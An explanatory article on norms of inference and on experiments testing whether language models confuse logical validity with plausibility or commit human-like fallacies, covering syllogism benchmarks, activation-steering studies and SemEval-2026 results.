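# Do language models reason by the norms of human inference? Deduction, probability, causation and acting on model outputs

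## Norms of inference and how language models produce answers

Large language models are computer programs that write text one small piece at a time. People now use them for work that consists largely of drawing conclusions, such as reading a contract, estimating a risk or judging whether a drug caused a rash. Human reasoning of this kind is judged correct or incorrect by standards called norms of inference. For example, a conclusion should follow from its premises, degrees of belief should be consistent with one another, and correlation should not be mistaken for causation. Whether language models meet these norms is mostly a question for experiment. But researchers need a standard to score the models against, and philosophers still disagree about how logic and probability theory bear on what people should believe.

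### Valid, sound and plausible

An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but it is not sound because both premises are false. The conclusion is also implausible. A statement is plausible when it agrees with what people know or believe about the world, whether or not it follows from anything.

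An argument can also be plausible but invalid. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the premises are that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and the conclusion is that he is a pope. All three statements were true during his papacy, but the argument is invalid because the premises allow for residents who aren't popes, such as a gardener. People find arguments like this hard to reject and arguments like the toaster one hard to accept. Psychologists call this influence of a conclusion's plausibility on how people judge arguments the content effect.

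Most logicians hold that an argument's validity depends only on its form, which is what remains when letters replace its subject matter. The form of an English sentence is not always obvious. "Tony is a ferocious tiger" implies that Tony is a tiger, but "Clinton is a lame duck" does not imply that Clinton is a duck, despite having the same grammar. Logicians avoid this problem by using artificial languages in which grammar and logical form match. Tests of language models mostly use ordinary English, so graders have already chosen one reading of each sentence, and an answer they mark wrong is sometimes correct under another reading.

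### Degrees of belief, and causes

Belief also comes in degrees, called credences. Someone may be 80 percent confident of rain, for example. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which require that no credence be negative and that the credences in a set of mutually exclusive possibilities covering every case add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person with incoherent credences, 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If credences set the prices this person will pay, they will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 and exactly one pays out, so the person loses $5 either way. Some philosophers dislike basing a norm of belief on a gambling loss, and someone who hates betting might refuse both tickets. A rival argument relies on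 accuracy instead. If a credence's error is its squared distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), then 0.725 and 0.275 have a smaller total error than 0.75 and 0.30, whether the claim is true or false.

Reasoners should update their credences on new evidence by conditionalization, which means setting the credence of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero and multiplying the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1. Suppose a scientist gives 0.2 to a theory that predicts a certain observation, 0.2 to the theory being false and the observation occurring anyway, and 0.6 to the theory being false and the observation not occurring. If the observation occurs, the 0.6 goes to zero, the other two numbers grow by a factor of 2.5, and the scientist's credence in the theory rises to 0.5. Conditionalization doesn't determine what the initial credences should be. A person with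 odd enough initial credences can see a hundred black ravens, update correctly, and end up less confident that the next raven will be black. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent starting point, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias. Coherence alone is a weak test, because a reasoner can pass it and still be badly wrong about the world.

Causal conclusions need assumptions that neither logic nor probability supplies. Suppose households with small loans turn out richer than households without them. The loans may have helped, or families with more land may both borrow more and earn more, with the loans having no effect. The figures on borrowing and income can look the same in both cases. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, quoted in a Center for Global Development post on microcredit, concludes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption"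 that observational studies cannot test. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) therefore emphasizes stating such assumptions openly. A reasoner who does so has a causal model, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, can be used to predict the effects of an intervention and to assess the truth or probability of claims about what would have happened had things gone differently. The norm is to distinguish correlation from causation and to infer one from the other only through an assumption that one is prepared to state.

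### From what follows to what to believe

The philosopher Gilbert Harman spent much of his career arguing, most fully in his 1986 book *Change in View*, that logic is not a set of instructions for thinking. Modus ponens is the principle that P and "if P then Q" together imply Q. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) points out that this is a relation among propositions, not a rule about what to believe. Reasoning, on his account, is the revision of one's beliefs, which can mean giving up old beliefs as well as adding new ones. Suppose a woman believes that a shop is open today and that if it is open, its lights are on. She then turns the corner and sees that the windows are dark. She should give up one of her two beliefs rather than conclude that the lights are on, and modus ponens cannot settle which one.

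Harman's second complaint is about clutter. Any belief has endless consequences, nearly all of them worthless, and a finite mind that tried to store them would have no room for anything else. He thinks even the weaker advice to avoid inconsistency has exceptions. A person who discovers a contradiction among their beliefs and has no time to trace its source may do best to keep those beliefs and avoid drawing inferences from the contradiction. Harman (2011) extends these points to probability theory in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, arguing that checking all of one's credences for coherence is computationally intractable, so spending much effort on it is not normally rational. He did not claim to have shown that logic is irrelevant to reasoning. In the 1984 paper he admits to feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning, and describes his failed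 attempt to say what.

John MacFarlane took up the challenge by looking for what he calls a bridge principle, which states how the fact that certain premises imply a conclusion bears on what someone ought to believe. The simplest candidate is that if your beliefs imply something, you ought to believe it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* recounts, this fails for Harman's reasons and for others. John Broome noticed that every proposition implies itself, so the principle would oblige people to believe whatever they already believe. It would also put anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic at fault for not believing a theorem that follows from them, even if its shortest proof had at least as many steps as there are protons in the visible universe.

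MacFarlane varied the principle in three ways, which combine to make eighteen versions: whether it concerns an obligation, a permission or merely a reason; whether it applies to believing the conclusion or just to not disbelieving it; and how much of the sentence the "ought" governs. The third matters most for the woman outside the shop. If the "ought" governs the whole sentence, so that she ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion, she can comply by dropping a premise, which is what she should do.

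Even that version runs into the preface paradox. The author of a careful history book believes each claim in it and also believes, on the strength of every other history book, that at least one of its claims is wrong. The claims together imply that none is wrong. MacFarlane's response is to accept that the author is caught between two obligations and will breach one. Hartry Field's is to move to degrees of belief. He requires only that, for a valid argument with *n* premises,

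credence in the conclusion ≥ (sum of the credences in the premises) − (*n* − 1).

A reasoner who gives two premises a credence of 0.9 each must give the conclusion at least 0.8. With a hundred premises at 0.99 each, the minimum is 99 − 99, or 0, so the author may be nearly sure of every claim in the book and still give no credence to the claim that all of them are true. One objection to Field is that this constraint now seems to come entirely from probability theory. Niko Kolodny goes further and denies that there are any norms of pure consistency. On his view, someone who believes both P and not-P has gone wrong simply because the evidence cannot favour both.

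Experimenters testing language models can set aside much of this dispute by asking about implication directly. The question "Assume that these premises are true. Does the conclusion follow?" has a correct answer whichever bridge principle is right, if any is. The dispute matters again when the question is what to believe. If a user tells a model two things and the model does not draw an absurd conclusion from them, it may be reasoning as the woman outside the shop does, and it would be a mistake to mark it down for failing to apply modus ponens.

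### Three comparisons

People often fall short of the norms of inference. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Harman distinguishes descriptive theories, which are about how people do reason, from normative theories, which are about how they ought to. The distinction matters when judging a machine's reasoning, because a machine that answers ten cents may be reasoning as many people do, but incorrectly.

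That gives two comparisons, of the model's answer with the norm and of the model's answer with what people say. A further one sets the process by which the model reached its answer against the steps that the norm describes. A pair of arguments adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the three can disagree:

- Every tiger is a mammal. No mammal is feathered. So no tiger is feathered.
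- Every spider monkey is an elephant. No elephant is an animal. So no spider monkey is an animal.

The two arguments share a form, and both are valid. A program that ignored the premises and answered "valid" whenever the conclusion was true would get the tiger argument right, and most people would give the same answer, but the program's method has nothing to do with validity. It would wrongly call the spider monkey argument invalid. Many people make the same mistake, because implausible conclusions make arguments seem invalid to them. The program would still get a perfect score on a test that contained only arguments like the one about tigers.

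Process is much the hardest of the three to study. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a survey of work on the reasoning of language models, Mondorf and Plank (2024) criticize researchers for concentrating on scores and neglecting how models reach their answers. One exception they describe is a study by Dziri and colleagues of a logic puzzle in which one works out from clues who lives in which house. Models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation solved it by matching patterns similar to ones in their training, and did poorly on new or more complex versions. Saparov and He translated each written step of a model's argument into formal logic and checked it. They found that larger models wrote more valid steps, but that many of these steps did not help to reach the conclusion. Those models are now well behind the best, so their error rates are out of date, but the methods are still useful.

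But checking written steps is not quite the same as checking the process that produced them. Harman warns that "reasoning" can mean an activity or its product, such as a written argument, and that a step-by-step argument may come from an activity that did not proceed step by step. He was writing about people, but the warning applies at least as well to a machine that writes out its steps.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

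A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, so an answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. This objective does not measure truth or validity, so a model that predicts human writing well will have to predict human mistakes, such as popular fallacies. But the last line of a proof is much easier to predict for a system that can work the proof out. Only testing can show which of these two effects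 matters more for a given kind of inference.

A large language model turns text into probabilities through dozens of layers. Each token enters as a long list of numbers. Each layer updates that list, using the lists for earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Researchers with access to a model can record its activations, or change them and see whether the answer changes too. These are the most direct ways available to study how the model produces an answer.

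A model that has had only this training continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning, and then usually on people's ratings of its answers. Most of the models in published experiments have been trained this way.

A tuned model that has to answer at once has a single pass through its layers to produce the first token of the answer. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, each token becomes input for later passes, so the text serves as scratch paper. This often improves answers a good deal, although how far the text reflects the computation behind the answer is a separate question. Mondorf and Plank report a theoretical argument that long chains ought to fail because early mistakes compound. If each step has a 98 percent chance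 of being right and errors are never corrected, a chain of fifty steps comes out wholly correct only about 36 percent of the time. That calculation does not apply to a model that rereads its work and corrects its errors.

Reasoning models routinely write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Over many problems the chains grow longer, and techniques like double-checking and trying another approach become common because they lead to correct answers more often. In the basic version of the method, the reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right answer by an invalid step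 gets the same reward as one that reaches it by a proof. The method is easiest to apply where answers are easy to check, which leaves out a lot of everyday inference.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe what these models do. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) discusses both a critique by researchers at Apple, who reported a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions, and successes such as gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI reasoning model solved in one attempt in May 2026. These successes show that the models' answers can meet a very exacting norm. They don't settle how the models reach those answers, and they provide little evidence about questions like the bat-and-ball problem, where the norm is easy to apply but a wrong answer is tempting. It also matters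 how an experimenter runs the model. Many current systems can run with a long chain of thought or with none, and a fallacy that appears when a model answers immediately may disappear when the same model can first reason for a few thousand tokens.

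## Judging validity when logic and belief disagree

Most experiments on the content effect use syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises, a conclusion and three terms. Each statement has one of four forms: all A are B, no A are B, some A are B, or some A are not B. One term appears in both premises and drops out of the conclusion. A short table settles which forms are valid, and an experimenter can fill any form with any subject matter, so validity and plausibility can vary separately. That gives four kinds of argument, which Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, illustrate with these examples:

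| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

Judging by logic and judging by belief give the same answer for the arguments about robins and mice, but different answers for those about whales and roses. The arguments about roses and mice have the same form, so anyone who accepts one and rejects the other is responding to something besides form.

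In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard reported that people often judge invalid syllogisms to be valid when the conclusion is believable. The most influential explanation, dual-process theory, holds that a fast, intuitive process proposes an answer from what the person already believes, and that a slower, deliberate process sometimes corrects it. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported a similar bias in language models in 2022, both in syllogisms and in Wason's selection task, a card puzzle about testing a rule. Their work showed that plausibility influenced the models' answers, but it did not identify the mechanism.

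### The size of the effect in ten open models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in ten models and then looked for its source in their activations. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All ten are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and inspect the model as it runs.

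The test covers every type of syllogism. Each of the two premises can take four forms, and the terms can be arranged in four ways, which makes 64 pairs of premises. If every category has at least one member, 27 of these pairs have a valid conclusion and 37 have none. For each pair, Bertolazzi and colleagues used ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, to write ten arguments with true conclusions and ten with false ones, for a total of 1,280. One valid argument with a false conclusion is "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats." The models had to answer "valid" or "invalid", either immediately or after writing a chain of thought.

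The content effect is the average of two gaps in accuracy, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones:

content effect = ½ × [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

When answering immediately, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged 100 percent of the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 60.9 percent of those with implausible ones, a gap of 39.1 points. On invalid arguments, it scored 98.0 percent when the conclusion was implausible and 67.5 percent when it was plausible, a gap of 30.5 points. The two gaps average 34.8 points, or 0.348 on a scale where 1 means that plausibility alone decides the answer. A model that called every argument invalid would score 0, because its accuracy within each group would be the same for plausible and implausible conclusions. A general reluctance to answer "valid" is therefore not counted as an effect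 of content.

All ten models showed some effect when they answered immediately, from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 28.7 percent of those with an implausible one. In nine of the ten models the gap was wider on valid arguments than on invalid ones, so the more typical mistake was to reject a valid argument because its conclusion was implausible. The models err in the same direction as people, but Bertolazzi and colleagues did not give people the same arguments, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models' bias is as strong.

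Most of the effect disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. It fell to just under 0.10 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to below 0.02 in Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-32B was the exception, with a small effect that was almost the same with or without written reasoning. On the main prompt, no model's effect exceeded 0.147, and all ten models judged at least 89 percent of the arguments correctly. The benefit depends on the model writing the steps. Under two other wordings of the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B mostly skipped them and answered directly, and its average effect over the three wordings was 0.226.

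Other experiments found a weaker benefit. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) scored models by multiplying their accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict. A chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 50.8 to 81.7 out of 100, but raised the older Mistral-7B's only from 30.2 to 34.3. Written reasoning steps can contain the same bias as an immediate answer, and in weak models they often seem to.

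### Directions for "valid" and "plausible"

To find out how plausibility influences judgements of validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded each layer's activations at the last token before the answer. They averaged these over the arguments that a model had called valid and subtracted the average for those it had called invalid. The result is a list of numbers that defines a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They sorted the arguments by the model's own answers, right or wrong, because they wanted to capture its working notion of validity. For plausibility, they had the models judge whether 1,056 single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true in the real world. The same subtraction gave a direction from "false" to "true".

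A subtraction like this always produces some direction, so the experimenters tested whether these directions affected the models' answers. They reran each model with the validity direction added to its activations if it had labelled an argument invalid, or subtracted if it had labelled the argument valid. This had almost no effect in early layers but flipped nearly every answer in late layers. The plausibility direction controlled judgements of truth in the same way and at similar layers.

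The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Their cosine similarity was between roughly 0.5 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, on a scale where 1 means that two directions coincide, 0 that they are at right angles and −1 that they are opposite. Any two tasks with two possible answers might produce similar directions, so Bertolazzi and colleagues added two control tasks. One was to classify requests as harmful or harmless, and the other was to classify one term as broader or narrower than another, using the vocabulary of the syllogisms. The directions for these tasks had a cosine similarity to the validity direction of between −0.17 and 0.13.

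Pushing a model towards "true" also pushed it towards "valid", as expected if the two directions overlap. In nine of the ten models, the direction from one task flipped more than three quarters of the answers in the other at at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half. The norm treats whether a conclusion follows and whether it is true as separate questions. In these models, the activations that decide one can also decide the other, so the fault is in the process as well as the answers.

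The overlap also helps to predict the size of the content effect, which rose by about 0.056 for each 0.1 increase in similarity across 57 combinations of model and prompt. But similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because it was about the same with and without a chain of thought, while the content effect was much smaller with one. Written reasoning may leave fewer arguments near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", where a small influence from plausibility could change the answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, many arguments lay near that boundary when the model answered immediately, but after a chain of thought they formed tighter groups further from it.

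Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the models' judgements of validity from their judgements of plausibility. They took the average activations over the whole validity task, subtracted the average over the whole plausibility task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single layer while the model judged validity without written reasoning. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. These are best-case results, from whichever layer worked best. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent, so it made about as many mistakes as before, but they now had little to do with whether the conclusion was plausible.

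Some of the similarity may also reflect the model preparing to give an approving answer, rather than the judgement itself. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and the directions come from the point just before the model produces one of them. The controls make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because "broader" and "narrower" are not words of approval or disapproval.

The experiment also does not explain where the overlap comes from. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect it comes from the training text. Most valid arguments people write down have true premises, so a model sees few examples that separate validity from truth. They did not test this. It is unclear whether the finding holds for much larger models, since outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed commercial systems.

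Maraia and colleagues intervened differently, pairing each argument with an abstract version, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y". They trained a small additional network to predict the activations for abstract versions from those for the originals. Mixing its predictions into the model's activations raised the average score of six models on English arguments from 58.1 to 97.0. Scores also improved in six other widely used languages, although the network had trained only on English. The improvement suggests that the models can reason abstractly when content doesn't interfere, but some of it may come from the added network. Training also pulled each argument towards abstract arguments of the same validity and away from those of the opposite validity, so the network may have learned to tell valid from invalid arguments itself.

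### A competition to remove the effect

Task 11 of SemEval-2026, part of a yearly series of competitions for language-processing systems, asked teams to build systems that judge validity regardless of plausibility. Its four subtasks covered syllogisms in English, English syllogisms hidden among irrelevant premises, and versions of both in twelve languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. The wording is looser than in the 1,280 arguments of Bertolazzi and colleagues. One item is invalid but has a true conclusion. Its premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and its conclusion is that every canine is a mammal.

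At least nine teams got a perfect score on plain English. One of them, described in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A". An ordinary program then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones, out of 256, so the language model didn't have to judge validity itself.

Other teams removed the content effect through training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on arguments with placeholders instead of real things, and it scored 96.3 percent. Before this training, the model had shown the largest content effect of the ten that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a much smaller language model on syllogisms generated by rules, which scored perfectly on two of the harder subtasks.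 A system can evidently master this test by learning a couple of dozen patterns, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds of argument.

Replacing words with symbols doesn't always help. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) took logic problems available in both English and standard logical notation, translated the logical versions into several other formal notations, and trained very small models on each version. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken labels. On one dataset, Flan-T5-large scored 0.688 in English and 0.278 in standard logical notation, while a smaller Flan-T5 model did better in a compact algebraic notation (0.350) than in English (0.126). The results suggest that unfamiliar symbols can hurt a small model's performance more than they help it, though the test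 had only 61 problems and did not measure plausibility.

The competition's own scores need careful reading. SemEval measured the content effect in percentage points and averaged two things: the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments, and the gap between valid and invalid ones. The numbers are therefore not comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, found a further problem. The English test had 191 arguments, or about 48 of each kind, and the measure counts the size of each gap but not its direction, so gaps that arise by chance do not cancel out. They calculated that a model with accuracy *a* on every kind of argument, and so with no bias at all, should still show an effect of about

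200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*)),

where *N* is the number of arguments of each kind. With *a* at 0.98 and *N* at 48, that comes to 2.3 points. Only four submissions to the plain English subtask had an effect significantly different from that of an unbiased model.

Kartáč and colleagues also checked the arguments that their system got wrong. In 10 of 21 cases from the practice data, the official answer was mistaken. One argument had the premises that all animals are flightless and every bird is an animal, and the conclusion that there are no birds that are not flightless. The answer key listed it as invalid, but it is valid. The final test seems free of such errors, though it still includes some arguments whose validity depends on how strictly one defines a syllogism.

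Muhamad and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash, asked directly, accepted this argument: no bikes are cars, every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. The answer key lists the argument as invalid, and they attribute the model's answer to the plausibility of the conclusion. But by the ordinary norm Gemini 3 Flash was right, since the conclusion follows from the second premise alone as long as there are any bikes. Kartáč and colleagues classify an argument of the same form, about birds, fish and animals, as logically valid even though it is not a proper syllogism.

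### Whether the effect survives in newer models

Published tests do not yet cover the strongest models of late 2026. In the best models tested, the content effect has nearly disappeared on short English syllogisms. When asked directly, Gemini 3 Flash judged 98.4 percent of the SemEval arguments correctly, with a content effect of 2.13 points. By the formula of Kartáč and colleagues, an unbiased model with that accuracy would show an effect of about 2.0, so the result shows no sign of bias. But the result depends on the set-up, since an initial experiment by Muhamad and colleagues on the original wording gave 92.1 percent accuracy and an effect of 10.6.

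On a harder version of the task, with irrelevant premises and twelve languages, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell to 87.0 percent and its content effect rose to 7.3 points, of which chance alone would produce about 5.5. Some of its mistakes in other languages were misreadings. For example, it took a Spanish sentence meaning "it is not the case that every key is an object" to mean that no keys are objects, and so rejected a valid argument.

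Poddar and colleagues tested fourteen models on 160 syllogisms and compared accuracy where logic and belief agree with accuracy where the two conflict. The difference was under 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, each of which was right at least 99 percent of the time. Some other models had very large differences, up to 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

Those large differences are hard to interpret. Poddar and colleagues class the conclusions of three quarters of the arguments as unbelievable, including all those about made-up things like "blargs" and "zimons". As a result, most of the arguments where logic and belief agree are invalid (64 of 82), and most of those where they conflict are valid (58 of 78). A program that rejected every argument without reading it would be right about 78 percent of the first group and 26 percent of the second, for an apparent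 bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16 percent of the valid arguments, so much of its apparent belief bias may come from a tendency to reject arguments whatever their content. The small differences for the four best models are easier to interpret, because a model that judges nearly every argument correctly can't have much of either bias.

A Japanese test, *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It used only valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which weaker models tend to reject. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, accepted up to 99.7 percent of them, while GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, accepted about 80 percent. A model that always answered "valid" would get full marks, so the test cannot establish that GPT-5-mini tells good arguments from bad ones. It does show that an unbelievable conclusion seldom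 leads GPT-5-mini to reject a valid argument.

The effect is easier to find when a model answers without reasoning first. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (November 2026) tested transitive inference, such as concluding that A is larger than C because A is larger than B and B is larger than C. Some orderings matched the real world and others reversed it, for example by ranking US states by population the wrong way round. Without reasoning, the models were more accurate on orderings that matched the facts. Qwen3-32B also showed this pattern, although it had the smallest content effect on syllogisms of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. When the models could reason first, their accuracy on the reversed orderings rose. Qwen3-32B needed more reasoning tokens for items further apart in the ordering.

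## Which fallacies models commit, and whether they are human ones

The content effect is one bias that people and language models share. Accuracy scores can't show whether they share others, because two reasoners can get the same score by making different mistakes. Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong, and 15 of its wrong answers are the ones people typically give. A stronger model gets 20 wrong, with 10 of these human-like errors. The share of errors that are human-like rises from 25 to 50 percent, even though their number falls from 15 to 10. A claim that models' mistakes are becoming more human may refer to either the share or the number, and one can rise while the other falls.

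### A theory that predicts human mistakes

To count human-like errors, an experimenter has to know which wrong answer people would give. Psychologists have recorded it for the famous puzzles, but models have probably met those puzzles in training, along with the solutions. A theory that predicts the human answer to new problems gets round this. The erotetic theory of reasoning, developed by Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas, makes such predictions ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, illustrate it with a card game:

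- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because John could have a queen, Bill a jack and Sally her king while Mary has no ace. About 60 percent of people say that it does follow.

According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question about which of two options is true, Mary's ace and a king or John's queen and a jack. They treat the second premise as the answer. Only the first option mentions a king, so they drop the second and are left with Mary's ace. The mistake is dropping the second option too early, since Sally could have a king in that case too.

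The reasoner would avoid the mistake by also asking whether Sally has a king in each situation, which gives four situations to consider. The premise "Sally has a king" then eliminates two, and in one of the remaining two Mary need not have an ace. Koralus says that a conclusion is in erotetic equilibrium if no further question of this kind would overturn it, and he has proved that conclusions in equilibrium meet the classical norms.

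The same procedure also produces correct inferences. Given "If there is an ace, there is a king" and "There is an ace", a reasoner asks whether there is an ace and a king or no ace, and the second premise rules out the case without an ace. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) predicted in *Humans in Humans Out* that if good and bad inferences come from one procedure, a model that learns to imitate good human reasoning should pick up the fallacies too, even from text in which most of the reasoning is correct.

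They tested three OpenAI models on 61 problems from Koralus's book on the theory. When the models had to produce a conclusion themselves, the share of answers that were fallacies predicted by the theory rose from 18 percent for GPT-3 to 34 percent for GPT-4. When the models had to judge whether a stated conclusion followed, that share barely rose, from 18 to 20 percent, and GPT-4 endorsed correct conclusions 72 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for GPT-3. So whether GPT-4 looked more prone to fallacies than GPT-3 depended on how the question was asked.

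### Thirty-eight models on 383 problems

Richardson and colleagues scaled this up with a program that writes new problems. The program starts from a few simple patterns, including modus ponens and a version of the card fallacy, alters them at random, and keeps a problem only if the theory predicts that people will draw a particular invalid conclusion. Each problem gets one of twelve themes, such as alchemy or newly discovered planets, with invented facts that nobody has prior beliefs about. The models had to say what, if anything, followed.

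In one problem, the premises are that moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible. This doesn't follow, because the first premise is always true and the second would hold if only asteroid B were visible. The repeated mention of moon 2 seems to have led the model to overlook the asteroid, as the theory predicts.

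For scoring, GPT-4.1-mini first translated each answer into logical notation without access to the premises. One program then checked whether the answer followed from the premises, and another checked whether the theory predicted it. An answer counted as a human-like fallacy if the theory predicted it but it did not follow from the premises.

Richardson and colleagues measured general capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Models with higher ratings tended to have a larger share of errors that were predicted fallacies (correlation 0.36). The pattern also held for estimated training compute, available for 19 of the models (correlation 0.49). Correctness averaged 40.6 percent and ranged from 18.6 to 91.7 percent, but did not correlate with the rating.

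The paper calls this inverse scaling, meaning that better models do worse, and describes an "increasing susceptibility" to particular fallacies. Its own figures don't support that, because the rating correlates with the share of a model's errors that were fallacies. Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between the rating and the share of all answers that were fallacies. The paper's test statistics imply that o1-mini, an early reasoning model, committed about two of the predicted fallacies, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost the same rating, committed nearly 90.

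The choice of problems could also explain part of the correlation, because all 383 were built to provoke particular errors. Weak models also misread premises and garble conclusions, so they make many other kinds of errors. As those become rarer, the errors the problems were built to provoke would make up a larger share of the rest, even if the models' reasoning had not become more human. The correlation does not distinguish this effect from another possibility raised in the paper, that stronger models train on more human-written reasoning that contains the fallacies.

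"Human-like" here also means "predicted by the theory", because Richardson and colleagues did not give the 383 problems to people. The theory has good experimental support on short problems about cards. But one of the generated problems has five premises about substances called darkonium and voidite, and it is unclear whether people would make the predicted mistake there or simply lose track of the premises.

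The lack of correlation between capability and correctness is less surprising given how correctness is measured. Any conclusion that follows from the premises counts as correct, apparently including the reply that nothing definite follows, so a model that always gave this reply would get a perfect score. The measure favors cautious answers, and there is no reason to expect models that are more popular on Chatbot Arena to be more cautious.

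The ratings date from April 2025, and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best. The study excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro because the scoring program could not read more than a fifth of its answers. The published prompts tell the model to answer immediately, and reasoning models had at most 2,400 tokens for thinking, so the results are mostly about quick answers. o1-mini committed only two fallacies, which hints that thinking first may remove many of them.

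### The order of the premises

If people treat one premise as a question and the next as its answer, the order of the premises should affect how often they go wrong, even though it doesn't affect the argument's validity, because an answer is harder to use when it comes before its question. *Illusory inferences* (Mascarenhas and Koralus, 2015) tested this on two groups of 120 people. In one problem, the first premise said that a hand of cards held either both an ace and a queen or both a king and a ten, and the second said that it held a king. In this order, between 90 and 94 percent of people drew the invalid conclusion, here that the hand held a ten. With the premises reversed, 81 to 84 percent did. This difference was evidence against a rival account, in which people simply match the second premise to whichever possibility mentions the same thing, since matching should work equally well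 in either order.

Reversing the premises also helped the models. Richardson and colleagues found that it significantly reduced fallacies in 27 of the 38 models. The share of fallacies that became correct answers ranged from 20 percent for Llama 3.2 3B to 88 percent for a version of GPT-3.5. In people, reversal removes only about a tenth of the fallacies, so the effect in models is in the same direction but much larger. Some of it may be noise, because the percentages cover only problems the model had already got wrong, and a second attempt would sometimes succeed anyway. In the paper's example, the reversed version also has a different theme.

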